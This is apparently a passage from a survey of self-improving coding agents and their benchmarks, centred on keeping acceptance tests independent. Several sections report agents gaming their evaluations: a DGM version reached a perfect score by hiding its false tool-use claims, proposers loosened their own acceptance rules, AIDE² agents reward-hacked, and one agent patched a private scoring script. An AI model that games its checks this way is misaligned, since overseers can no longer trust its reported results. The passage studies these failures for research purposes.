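HGM has no such oracle, and the theorem gives no guarantee for HGM's estimate of CMP. There is no bound on how far that estimate may be from the true value, or on how much a wrong estimate would worsen the results. The theorem also counts only modifications, not tests, against the budget, whereas HGM's experiments limited the number of tests.

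### How well the estimate matched later success

Wang and colleagues checked the estimate on the finished family trees of HGM, the DGM and SICA. They measured the correlation between the number each method uses to judge an agent and the highest score among that agent's descendants. The DGM and SICA judge an agent by its own score, while HGM uses the clade estimate. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

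| | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | Polyglot, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.873 |
| DGM | 0.285 | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.444 | 0.274 |

The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more tests. On SWE-bench Verified, much of HGM's lead depends on this weighting. Without the weighting, HGM scores 0.512, only slightly above SICA's 0.444.

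The correlations for the DGM and SICA support the main criticism of benchmark scores, that a good score is a fairly poor predictor of how well an agent's descendants will do. The evidence that HGM can predict this is weaker. Its estimate uses the results of descendants, which become available only as the search proceeds. To avoid counting the answer as part of the prediction, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, but the remaining branches still come from the finished tree. HGM's high correlations therefore show that different branches from the same ancestor tend to do similarly well, not that HGM could have identified the best ancestors early on.

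The data points are also not independent, because a single excellent agent sets the target for all its ancestors. Each method's correlation comes from its own tree, so the three correlations are based on different sets of agents.

### Results on SWE-bench and Polyglot

In the main comparison, all three methods started from the same agent and could run up to 800 tests. GPT-5 modified the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 40%. HGM's best agent reached 56.67%, the DGM's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. HGM used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM 1,231, or 2.38 times as many. SICA kept running into errors after 360 tests because its requests had become too long for the model.

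HGM solved 34 tasks and the DGM solved 32, on the same tasks that guided the search. That difference could easily be chance. HGM also used far fewer CPU-hours, which Wang and colleagues attribute to running modifications and tests in parallel. Both methods had the same limit on tests, so the saving doesn't come from running fewer of them. A version of the DGM with the same scheduling might save much of this time without using CMP.

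The pattern on Polyglot was similar, with two smaller Qwen models in place of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Starting from 20.3%, HGM reached 30.5%, the DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%. HGM took 347 CPU-hours, SICA 572 and the DGM 2,385.

A longer run, which used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark with 300 tasks, of which 93 also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the other 207, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent, a difference of 11 tasks. The search had never used these 207 tasks, so this gain is better evidence of a real improvement than the 61.4%.

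Wang and colleagues say the agent's design reaches human level. SWE-agent, a leading scaffold written by people, solved 39.6% of the 207 unseen tasks with the same GPT-5 mini, one fewer than HGM's agent. With the stronger GPT-5, HGM's agent scored 57.3% on all 300 tasks. The best officially checked entry at the time scored 56.7%, but it used Claude 4 Sonnet, so this comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect.

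### Good descendants and good improvers

An agent can have good descendants because it is skilled at modifying code, or because its own code is a good starting point. CMP does not distinguish between the two. The difference doesn't matter for a search that only needs a good final agent, but it does matter for the claim that agents become better at improving themselves.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, show why the history of a run can't settle this question when each agent modifies only itself. Suppose two starting agents both score zero, and any improver would raise the first by 10 points and the second by 80. If an early improver works on the first and a later improver works on the second, the later one appears 70 points better, although the two are equally skilled. Collecting more histories of the same kind would not help, because each improver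 would still work on a different starting agent.

One recommended comparison is a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver modify the same starting agent with the same budget, and researchers compare the results. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four did this. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related measure from the Hyperagents project, in which the improving agent stays fixed and its best child is selected on one set of tasks and scored on another. The paper adds that improvers can use different amounts of resources to produce the same number of new versions, so a fair comparison should also record the tests run, the text processed by the model and the computing time.

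### Giving the proposer more evidence

HGM changed how a system chooses which agent to modify, but each modification still started from the log of one failed task. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps HGM's selection method but changes which logs the agent works from. Sometimes the agent receives its own logs from two tasks and looks for a weakness common to both. At other times, it receives a log of the same task from an agent on another branch. If the other agent succeeded, the failing one tries to adapt that approach to its own code, without copying files. To make such comparisons possible, the system more often tests agents on tasks that some agent has already failed.

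In the comparison, HGM and the Mendel version used the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), the same first agent, 200 tests and 24 modifications. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, while the Mendel version raised it to 78.3%, solving three more tasks than HGM. On a Polyglot subset, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel version raised it to 93.2%.

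The Polyglot lead is large, but another result from the same experiment suggests that single runs can vary considerably. The Mendel version without comparisons between agents scored 74.6%, lower than HGM, even though it could still compare logs from different tasks. Either the rest of the method lowered the score on its own, or chance accounts for several points. According to the paper, the high cost limited the number of repeated runs.

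Results on a different benchmark also support the Mendel version. The researchers tested the agents from the Polyglot runs on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects. The first agent scored 16.7%, HGM's agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shares evidence more widely. It picks two parents at a time and gives each one the logs and past code changes of both. It ranks possible parents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. Novelty is high for agents that solve different tasks from the agents most similar to them, so an agent with a modest score can become a parent if it solves tasks that others fail.

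On SWE-bench Verified, this system reached 71.0% and a re-implementation of the DGM reached 56.7%. Both runs used the same sequence of Claude models, created the same number of agents and cost about $13,000. The best agent combined ideas from 17 ancestors, against nine for the DGM's best, which fits the explanation that sharing keeps useful tools from remaining in one branch. The size of the lead is uncertain because the two scores may come from different task sets. No whole number of solved tasks gives 71.0% on a set of 60 or 56.7% on a set of 500, though each score is possible on the other set. Weng and colleagues did not compare their system with HGM.

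### Judging code before running it

A new agent has no test results, so HGM's draw for it can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of its code. Two methods from autumn 2026 use the code to judge agents earlier.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses a language model to compare the new agent's code with that of up to ten strong agents, one at a time. The language model receives neither the benchmark tasks nor any results. The system combines the verdicts with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a strength θ and sets the probability that agent *i* beats agent *j* to θᵢ ÷ (θᵢ + θⱼ). An agent that ranks highly can become a parent before its tests finish. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, whereas testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs $6.

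On Polyglot, this method scored 31.1% in 224 CPU-hours, compared with HGM's 30.5% in 347. Both methods used the same models to modify the agents and attempt the tasks, but Fu and colleagues also used the larger model as the judge. They created 30 agents with up to 54 tests each, so they may have run about twice HGM's 800 tests. They also scored their agent on all 225 tasks, while HGM's 30.5% matches 18 tasks out of 59 but no whole number of tasks out of 225. The accuracy figures therefore don't show which method is better.

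The experiments with and without a judge are more informative. With o3-mini attempting the tasks, the search scored 29.8% without a judge and 35.1% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Three further runs with a judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. GPT-5.4 is much stronger than o3-mini, so some of the gain came from outside the agent. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as the judge, the search scored 31.6%.

Fu and colleagues also show that a search score can be misleading. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line, one agent solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search, up from 14 for the initial agent. In three repeats of the full benchmark, it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the initial agent's 29.2%. The judge selected an agent that had solved 18 of the 50, which averaged 36.7%. The judge had detected from the code that the main new feature of the agent that solved 19 was switched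 off by default.

Darzi and colleagues predict the value of a code change with a weighted sum of the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the change. To find the weights, they first test 96 changes. The system then proposes eight changes at a time and tests only the one with the highest predicted value.

They compared this with HGM's rule for choosing parents, leaving out HGM's separate decisions about testing. Each method ran 12 times per setting, with the same models and number of tests. On Polyglot, the 96 preliminary changes left room for only 24 more with the formula, compared with 144 under HGM's rule. On held-out Polyglot tasks, the formula scored 28.4% and HGM's rule 25.7% with GPT-4o, and 65.2% and 64.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the formula led by 1.9 points with GPT-4o (95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7) and by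 0.1 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Dream-RSI* (2026) evaluates the search strategy instead of a single change. It stores the results of a completed search and replays them to see how other strategies would have chosen among the same branches. The replay needs no new tests, but it can't show what a strategy would have found in branches the original search never created.

The table covers the four methods with a direct comparison.

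| Method | What it changes | Result | Same models? | Same budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mendel Gödel Machine* | Evidence given to the proposer | 78.3%, HGM 73.3% (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | Yes |
| Weng and colleagues | Choice of parents and shared evidence | 71.0%, DGM 56.7% (SWE-bench Verified) | Yes | Same number of agents, similar cost |
| Fu and colleagues | A judge ranks agents before tests finish | 31.1%, HGM 30.5% (Polyglot) | Yes, but with an added judge | Unclear |
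| Darzi and colleagues | A formula picks which change to test | 28.4%, HGM's parent rule 25.7% (Polyglot, GPT-4o) | Yes | Yes |

In repeated runs by Darzi and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs of the same method was 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the setting. If single runs vary as much on SWE-bench Verified, chance could explain both HGM's 3.3-point lead over the DGM and the Mendel version's 5-point lead over HGM. Chance would be a much less plausible explanation for the Mendel version's 15-point lead on Polyglot.

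## Keeping the acceptance test independent

The search methods compared so far differ in which agents they build on and test, but they all rely on an accurate score. A search that selects for high scores favours any change that raises them, including changes that affect only the test. Designers of test-based systems therefore usually keep the acceptance test out of the system's reach. A Gödel machine needs no such restriction. It may rewrite even its own proof checker, because it must first prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

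### Why a test cannot vouch for its own replacement

Suppose a coding agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and a rule in its own folder keeps any new version that solves more. The proposer writes a version that solves 52 tasks and also changes the rule to accept everything. The old rule accepts this version because 52 is more than 50 and changing the rule doesn't affect the task score. From then on, the program installs every change, however bad. This can happen unintentionally if a proposer loosens the rule just to simplify the code, as some of STOP's improvers did with their call limits.

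A Gödel machine's proof would have to account for the bad versions that a looser acceptance rule would let in later, whereas a test on 100 tasks measures only what the new version can do now.

Researchers might detect the damage with a longer trial, letting a copy modify itself for 50 rounds under the new rule and then scoring it on the original tasks. This would take far more computation than one test, and it would work only if the copy had not changed the original test, so at least one measurement has to stay beyond the system's control.

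### Three kinds of independence

A test can be independent of the system it judges in three ways:

- **Protection from editing.** The system cannot change the tasks, the correct answers, the code that calculates the score or the records that this code reads.
- **Unseen tasks.** Neither the agent nor its proposer had access to the test's tasks while the agent was changing.
- **Separate errors.** The test does not make the same mistakes as the system.

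A test can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the sorting program's test runs on another computer and uses 100 new lists, so the program can't edit the test or prepare for it. The test takes its expected answers from a reference routine written by the same language model that wrote the program. If both the routine and the program ignore minus signs, the program gets a perfect score even though it puts −5 after 3. Answers from a person or an older, well-tested program would expose the error.

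In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agents couldn't edit the scoring, but the model that proposed their changes had access to the private tests. The remedy is to report results on other tasks, since protecting the test more strictly would not have helped. Darzi and colleagues divided Polyglot's 225 tasks into 16 for fitting their formula, 64 for guiding the search and choosing the final agent, and 145 for measuring that agent.

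It is easier to hide the benchmark tasks from a judge than to keep the judge from sharing the proposer's errors. In the search by Fu and colleagues, the judge never saw the tasks or any results, so it could not pass on answers. But in their run with Qwen models, one large model both proposed the changes and judged them. If that model overrates a certain kind of tool, it will tend to propose such tools and then prefer the agents that have them. This does limited damage because the judge only influences which agents the search extends and tests first, while the benchmark still measures how many tasks they solve.

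### A better score without a cure

Protecting the scoring code is not enough if the system can change the evidence that the code reads. Zhang and colleagues ran into this in a side experiment where they let the DGM modify its agents to reduce how often they falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version reached a perfect score without fixing the problem, because its changes had affected what the scoring could detect.

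The score counted detected false claims, so a search could lower it either by reducing false claims or by weakening their detection. Suppose an agent makes 20 false claims and the test detects 15. A change that stops all 20 and a change that hides all 20 would both lower the score from 15 to zero. The researchers could distinguish the two because they had a record of the changes and could read what the agent had done.

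A formula can have a similar weakness even if its code never changes. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, describe agents that rewrite optimisation software, which searches for the lowest value of a formula. They score a program by how much of the distance from its starting value to the best possible value it covers:

score = (starting value − final value) ÷ (starting value − best possible value)

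If the best possible value is 0, a program that starts at 100 and ends at 10 scores 90%. A modified version that starts at 1,000 and also ends at 10 would score 99%, although its answer is no better. This case is hypothetical, and a fixed starting point would rule it out. But Yu and colleagues also list the testing procedure among the project files that their agents work on. A score from such a project is convincing only if the researchers recalculate it with their own copy of the test.

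### What each system can change

Three systems from 2026 draw the line between editable and fixed parts differently. Hyperagents can edit the procedure that proposes changes, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine can replace its evaluators. AIDE² uses a hidden evaluation to decide which changes to keep. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built AIDE² at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

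| System | What the system can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof checker and utility function, at first only with a proof | The hardware and the storage reserved for it |
| Success-story algorithm | The policy and, in one design, the timing of evaluations | The rule for undoing changes and the source of rewards |
| STOP | The improver, including its rule for choosing the best candidate | The utility function, the meta-utility and the language model |
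| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and way of working | The diagnosis of failures, the choice of parents, the archive and the scoring |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The choice of parents, the distribution of tests and the scoring |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure that proposes changes | In the main experiments, the choice of parents and the scoring |
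| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, their evaluators and the procedure that proposes changes | The labelled examples, the rule for replacing evaluators and the code that runs the search |
| AIDE² | The code of the research agent, including how it picks the solution to submit | The hidden scores, the budgets and the rule for keeping a rewrite |

Some of the fixed parts are more important to protect than others. A bad rule for choosing parents wastes part of the budget, but it cannot make a poor agent look good as long as the scoring is sound. Zhang and colleagues therefore took a fairly small risk when they let hyperagents modify this rule in a preliminary experiment. STOP's editable selection rule is riskier because it decides which single version survives, and no archive preserves the others.

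### Hyperagents: changing how changes are made

In the DGM, a fixed procedure examined a failed task and wrote the request for the next change. That procedure was designed for coding, so people had to adapt it for other kinds of work. A hyperagent combines the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes in one program. The proposing code can read the archive and earlier results and edit any part of the program, including itself.

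On Polyglot, this flexibility brought no clear gain. Over five runs, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a rise from 14.2% to 30.7% for the DGM. The benefits appeared outside coding. In one task, the agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, they wrote reward formulas for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test, which it does best by jumping.

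The table gives median scores on held-out tasks.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0% | 0 |
| DGM, adapted to these tasks by hand | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed proposer | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The scores of 0% for paper decisions make the gains look larger than they are. The first agent failed because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format. The difference between hyperagents and the DGM adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The clearer result is that hyperagents did at least as well without anyone adapting the proposer for them.

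The researchers also tested whether the proposer itself had improved, using the kind of swap test that Chen and colleagues recommend. They moved hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each proposer fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original proposer achieved a median gain of 0 points, and the hyperagents from the earlier runs achieved 63. The improvement came almost entirely from the proposer, since transferring only the evolved proposer gave a gain of 62 points, while transferring only the evolved task-solving code gave 10.

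The evolved proposers had added tools for comparing scores across versions and for keeping notes. According to one set of notes, an early version of the agent rejected too many papers, and a later correction went so far the other way that the agent accepted 94% of them. The next proposal was meant to land somewhere in between.

The advantage was smaller in longer runs where the proposer could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started with the evolved code reached 64% on mathematics grading and those that started from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not significant. The evolved proposer probably gave the search a head start, but the experiment does not show that it improved the final result.

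The agents had no access to the test tasks in any of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues note that this prevents direct leaks but does not stop an agent from exploiting weaknesses in the tasks that guide the search. They kept the evaluation fixed for stability and safety, and list this as a limit on how far the system can modify itself.

### AIDE²: acceptance on hidden scores

AIDE² improves an agent that does research on AI software. The agent receives a program and a budget in dollars, tries out changes to the program, sees a public score for each attempt, and submits one solution. AIDE² then scores that solution on data the agent never sees and averages these private scores over all tasks. AIDE² keeps a rewritten agent only if its average is higher than that of the best agent so far.

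The main run lasted eight days, tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

Across the three runs, about a quarter of the scored rewrites that failed had a higher public score than the agent they would have replaced. A rule based on public scores would have accepted them. Some may have been real improvements, because the private scores also vary by chance, but the fraction measures how often the two scores disagreed.

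Hiding the data did not make the private score completely independent of the search. The program that wrote the rewrites saw the average private score of every earlier agent, so it could learn what raised that average without seeing the data behind it. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Hand-built agent |
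|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine learning research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent did better than the first on all four, so its gains were not limited to the tasks used in the search. Its lead over the hand-built agent is clear in the programming contests but well within the margin of error on FML-Bench. The weather result is based on one task and three runs per agent.

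The researchers also measured how often the agents produced solutions that only appeared to work. They had agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, then used these programs to train real models. They counted it as reward hacking if a program seemed more than 2% faster on its own but lost over half of its speed-up in real training, or crashed there. The rate fell from 55% of 38 cases for the first agent to 32% for the last. The hand-built agent's rate was 39%.

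Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system selected against reward hacking only indirectly, because an agent whose solutions worked only on the public data would get a low private score. The final agent also included a reminder in every coding request to its language model that the code would be judged on hidden data. Even so, almost a third of the cases counted as reward hacking.

The hidden test was not fully isolated from the agent. A private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single one failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The researchers describe the patch as a repair, and the original behaviour was clearly a fault. But if code in the agent can change how a private scoring script behaves, a harmful change might get through the same way. The patch may also account for some of the increase from 0.703 to 0.778, though it can't explain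 the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

In the main run, the hand-built agent did all the rewriting, so the agent being improved was not strictly modifying itself. The researchers then had an evolved agent do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 with the hand-built agent. They consider three runs too few to show which agent was the better improver.

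### Errors in a fixed test

A test can be wrong even if nobody tampers with it. STOP's scoring function, for example, returned accuracies above 1000%. SWE-bench Verified is a more serious case because many researchers relied on it. Zhang and colleagues chose it for the DGM because all 500 of its tasks were supposed to be solvable.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, which it had chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. The research organisation Epoch AI rates the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

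A test might require a function name that the task description never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails. An agent can pass by guessing the name, or because its language model memorized the original solution during training, so passing is better evidence of luck or memory than of programming ability.

The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct solution that differed from the original, an agent that correctly solved all 500 problems could score as low as 84%. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, which probably contain fewer faults of this kind because models solved them more often.

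The audit makes the DGM's 50.0% an unreliable estimate of how many real problems the agent can solve. The score may be too low because faulty tests rejected good solutions, or too high because the language model remembered solutions it had already seen. The comparison between the first agent and the best one is more reliable, because both used the same model and attempted the same tasks. A task that neither can pass does not affect the difference between their scores. Comparisons between different language models are less reliable, because one model may have seen more of the solutions than the other.

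A search can also make a faulty test more harmful. The faults in a benchmark add a fixed amount of error to the result when a person uses it once, but they influence which versions survive when a program uses it to choose among hundreds. For instance, an agent that copies the original programmers' style might pass more of the faulty tests and be selected as a parent more often.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: a reviewer that changes with the agent

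Another disadvantage of fixed tests is that some kinds of work don't have a good one. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has a similar check for a new research paper. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes a system that instead uses a language model as a reviewer and improves that reviewer during the search.

If the reviewer could change at any time, scores from different days would not be comparable. The system therefore divides the search into periods called epochs:

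1. During an epoch, one reviewer stays fixed and judges the work of all agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system creates rival reviewers and tests them on examples with known answers. For papers, these are real submissions with the conference's decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, the rival with the best score takes over if it beats the current reviewer. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. After a change, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the agents and their work, and the new reviewer judges old work again only when the search needs it.

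The scores in step 3 are cautious estimates, similar to those the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to rank its final agents, but they can still be wrong. If each estimate is within η of the reviewer's true accuracy on the labelled examples, the new reviewer can be at most 2η less accurate than the old one. For example, if η is 3 percentage points, a reviewer with a true accuracy of 80% might score 77% and be replaced by a new reviewer that scores 78% but has a true accuracy of 75%.

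The main baseline could also edit its own proposer and used the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, but it kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the changing reviewer supplemented ordinary tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline. These percentages would fit a set of only 28 tasks, in which case the lead would be two tasks. On Polyglot, the agent scored 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%.

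For research papers, the reviewer was the only source of scores. The researchers had four language-model reviewers judge papers by the final writing agents from both systems. The two systems had used about the same amount of model text in their searches. The table gives the share of papers each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Writer from the system with fixed evaluators | Writer from the Red Queen system |
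|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from Sakana's AI Scientist project | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from the Hyperagents project | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the system with fixed evaluators | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen system | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The writer from the Red Queen system did better with all four reviewers, though by only one percentage point with Sakana's. Three of the four came from other systems, so the improvement was not limited to its own system's reviewer. But the reviewers' acceptance rates for its papers ranged from 2% to 81%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. No human reviewed the papers, and all four reviewers are language models that may share preferences human experts do not have.

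The results for mathematical proofs show that a single grader can change which system comes out ahead. The Red Queen system's best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 out of 7 points, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. However, one of the three graders also came from the Red Queen system, and without that grader the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The human-designed system also received full marks on more of its proofs, 55.0% against 48.3%. There were too few proofs for any of these differences to be reliable.

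### Correcting a biased reviewer

The reviewer from the system with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers by people. A reviewer with this bias can give a writing agent good scores for writing like a language model. The Red Queen researchers tried to correct the bias by collecting the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them.

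The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the AI papers, and it agreed with the conference's decision 80% of the time. This nearly removed the difference in acceptance rates but does not show that the new rates are right. The conference had accepted half of the human papers in the data, so the reviewer was now too strict with human papers. Equal rates would also be a mistake if the AI papers were worse on average, which is unknown because no expert had judged them.

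This correction makes the check on new reviewers less independent. The labelled examples are fixed and come from outside the system, but the collection of AI papers depends on what the writers produced and what the old reviewer accepted. The reward also treats every paper in the collection as deserving rejection, so accepting a good paper that the old reviewer rightly accepted would count against a new reviewer.

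### Who judges changes to the judge?

The case for changing the test is that a fixed one limits what a system can learn. Once agents solve nearly all the tasks, the scores no longer separate good changes from bad ones. A fixed test also can't reward qualities it doesn't measure, and its faults remain throughout the search.

The argument against changing the acceptance test is that any change must itself be judged. The Red Queen system evaluates its reviewers against labelled examples, but those labels can be wrong. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct. A reviewer that is always right then scores 90%, while one that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100% and replaces it. To correct the labels, the researchers would need a better judge, whose decisions somebody would also have to check.

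Every design stops this chain somewhere. In the Gödel machine, the present axioms and utility function determine whether a new checker or utility function is acceptable. The success-story algorithm gets its rewards from the environment, and the Red Queen system got its labels from conference reviewers and human graders. Even systems with editable evaluators leave something outside their own control, so the practical question is which part to keep fixed.

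It makes sense to keep the examples that test the reviewer fixed and let the reviewer change, because people can often judge existing work more easily than they can write an automatic test for all future work. One set of judged papers can also help train reviewers for papers nobody has written yet. But a reviewer may do well on the old papers and badly on new ones, especially after agents have learned to tailor their papers to it. Fresh human judgements of the agents' own work would test this directly, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

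A less ambitious approach is to let people change the test between runs. OpenAI's audit did this for SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers who corrected STOP's scoring function did it on a smaller scale. After such a correction, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, and an archive may contain agents that were admitted because of the fault. Deleting the old scores, as the Red Queen system does when it replaces a reviewer, would be useful here too.

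### Human review and release tests

A person who reads the changes can notice things that a score misses, as the researchers did in the DGM's experiment on false claims. In the AIDE² run, a rewrite appeared about every two hours, so one engineer could perhaps have kept up during working hours. A faster system would soon produce more changes than people could read. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could eventually change much faster than humans can check or understand them.

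The changes can also be hard to judge even with enough time. Srikanth and colleagues write that their final agent is difficult to interpret, and that they don't know which of its components improve performance and which are useless remnants of earlier steps. They replayed past runs and found that one rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with lucky scores, had never changed a choice. A reviewer who only read the code could easily have thought the rule made the agent more reliable.

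Human reviewers can also approve a flawed test or change. SWE-bench Verified had passed human review before the audit found its faults. Reviewers are more useful if somebody tells them what to look for, and they should not have to rely on the system's own description of a change.

Before they see a new version, developers can also write down which tests it must pass. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies this idea to a program that supervises the actions of AI agents and can propose changes to its own rules. Each new capability has to pass tests that a machine can check, and certain safety properties must hold at every stage. Because the criteria are set in advance, developers can't relax them to suit a version they already like.

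The system may automatically apply changes that tighten its rules, but a person must approve any that loosen them. It also automatically closes a proposal if its predicted effect turns out to be wrong. Treating tightening and loosening differently is practical because the self-modifying part can write only to these rules, and a program can check whether a new rule permits fewer actions than the old one. No comparable check exists for a rewritten coding agent. A tighter rule can still do harm, for example by blocking a message that would alert an operator to a fault.

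One of the safety properties is that no action can take effect without a permit from the controlling part of the program. A checker went through about one million possible states of a simplified model and found no violation. To confirm that the checker could find faults, the developers also gave it a deliberately broken model, and it produced the shortest sequence of steps that led to a violation. This is close to a proof, but it covers only the simplified model of how the parts work together, not the language models that decide which actions to request.

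Release tests also cover only the requirements that somebody thought of in advance. The optimised permission checkers described at the beginning would have passed such tests, because they became unsafe only after the researchers added a new rule. To catch the problem, developers would have had to add a test for the new rule and run it on the versions already in use.

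## What guarantees a test can give

Even a faultless test that the system can neither see nor change may give the wrong answer, because it covers only a sample of the tasks the system will face. Statistical methods can limit how often this leads to a false acceptance, but they require substantial resources, and the limits hold only under certain assumptions.

### Sampling error

Suppose an agent would solve a share *p* of all possible tasks. On *n* tasks picked at random, its score has a standard error, or typical deviation from *p*, of

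√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is about 6.5 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% within two. The same agent could easily score 44% on one set of 60 tasks and 56% on another.

A comparison between two agents has a larger error, because both scores vary. If each agent attempts a different set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 5 points. The error is usually smaller if both attempt the same tasks, since a task that both solve or both fail doesn't affect the difference. Suppose that on 200 shared tasks, a new version solves 20 that the old one fails, and the old one solves 10 that the new one fails. The new version leads by 5 points, with a standard error of 2.7. If the two were equally good, the new version would win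 at least 20 of those 30 tasks about 5% of the time.

### Why the best of 80 scores is too high

The best score in a search is usually inflated by luck. If 80 versions would each solve half of all tasks, and each attempts 60, the highest score will be about 66% on average, even though no version is better than any other.

In a real search, some versions are better than others, so the top score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the true rates of 80 versions follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors in their scores are independent.

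| Tasks per version | Standard error | Average best score | Average true rate of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 70% | 57% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 65% | 60% |

With 60 tasks, more than half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is luck. Using 200 tasks selects a better winner, though its score is lower. Luck inflates the lead less if all versions attempt the same tasks, because an easy set then raises every score together. The Darwin Gödel Machine's smaller gain on the full Polyglot set is consistent with this inflation.

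The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks. Selection does not bias the new score, because that score was not used to choose the winner.

### Why old tasks make a weaker test

Fresh tasks matter even if the system never sees the correct answers. Suppose an agent has to answer 60 yes-or-no questions it knows nothing about. It submits 100 sheets of random answers and learns only which sheets scored above 50%. On average, 45 of them do. The agent then answers each question the way most of those high-scoring sheets did. It will get about 78% of the 60 questions right, but still only 50% of new ones.

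The agent extracted the answers from 100 pieces of feedback, each only "above 50%" or "not above 50%". A search that keeps every higher-scoring version can do the same more slowly. Each decision carries a little information about the test tasks into the code, so later scores on those tasks become less reliable.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, propose a Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a statistical test. It separates the search for a candidate from the evidence used to confirm it:

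1. The proposer finds a candidate by any method and may use all earlier results.
2. The system fixes the candidate, the current version, the testing procedure and the allowed probability of error.
3. Both versions attempt freshly drawn tasks. The system accepts the candidate only if the result would be sufficiently unlikely for a candidate that is no improvement.

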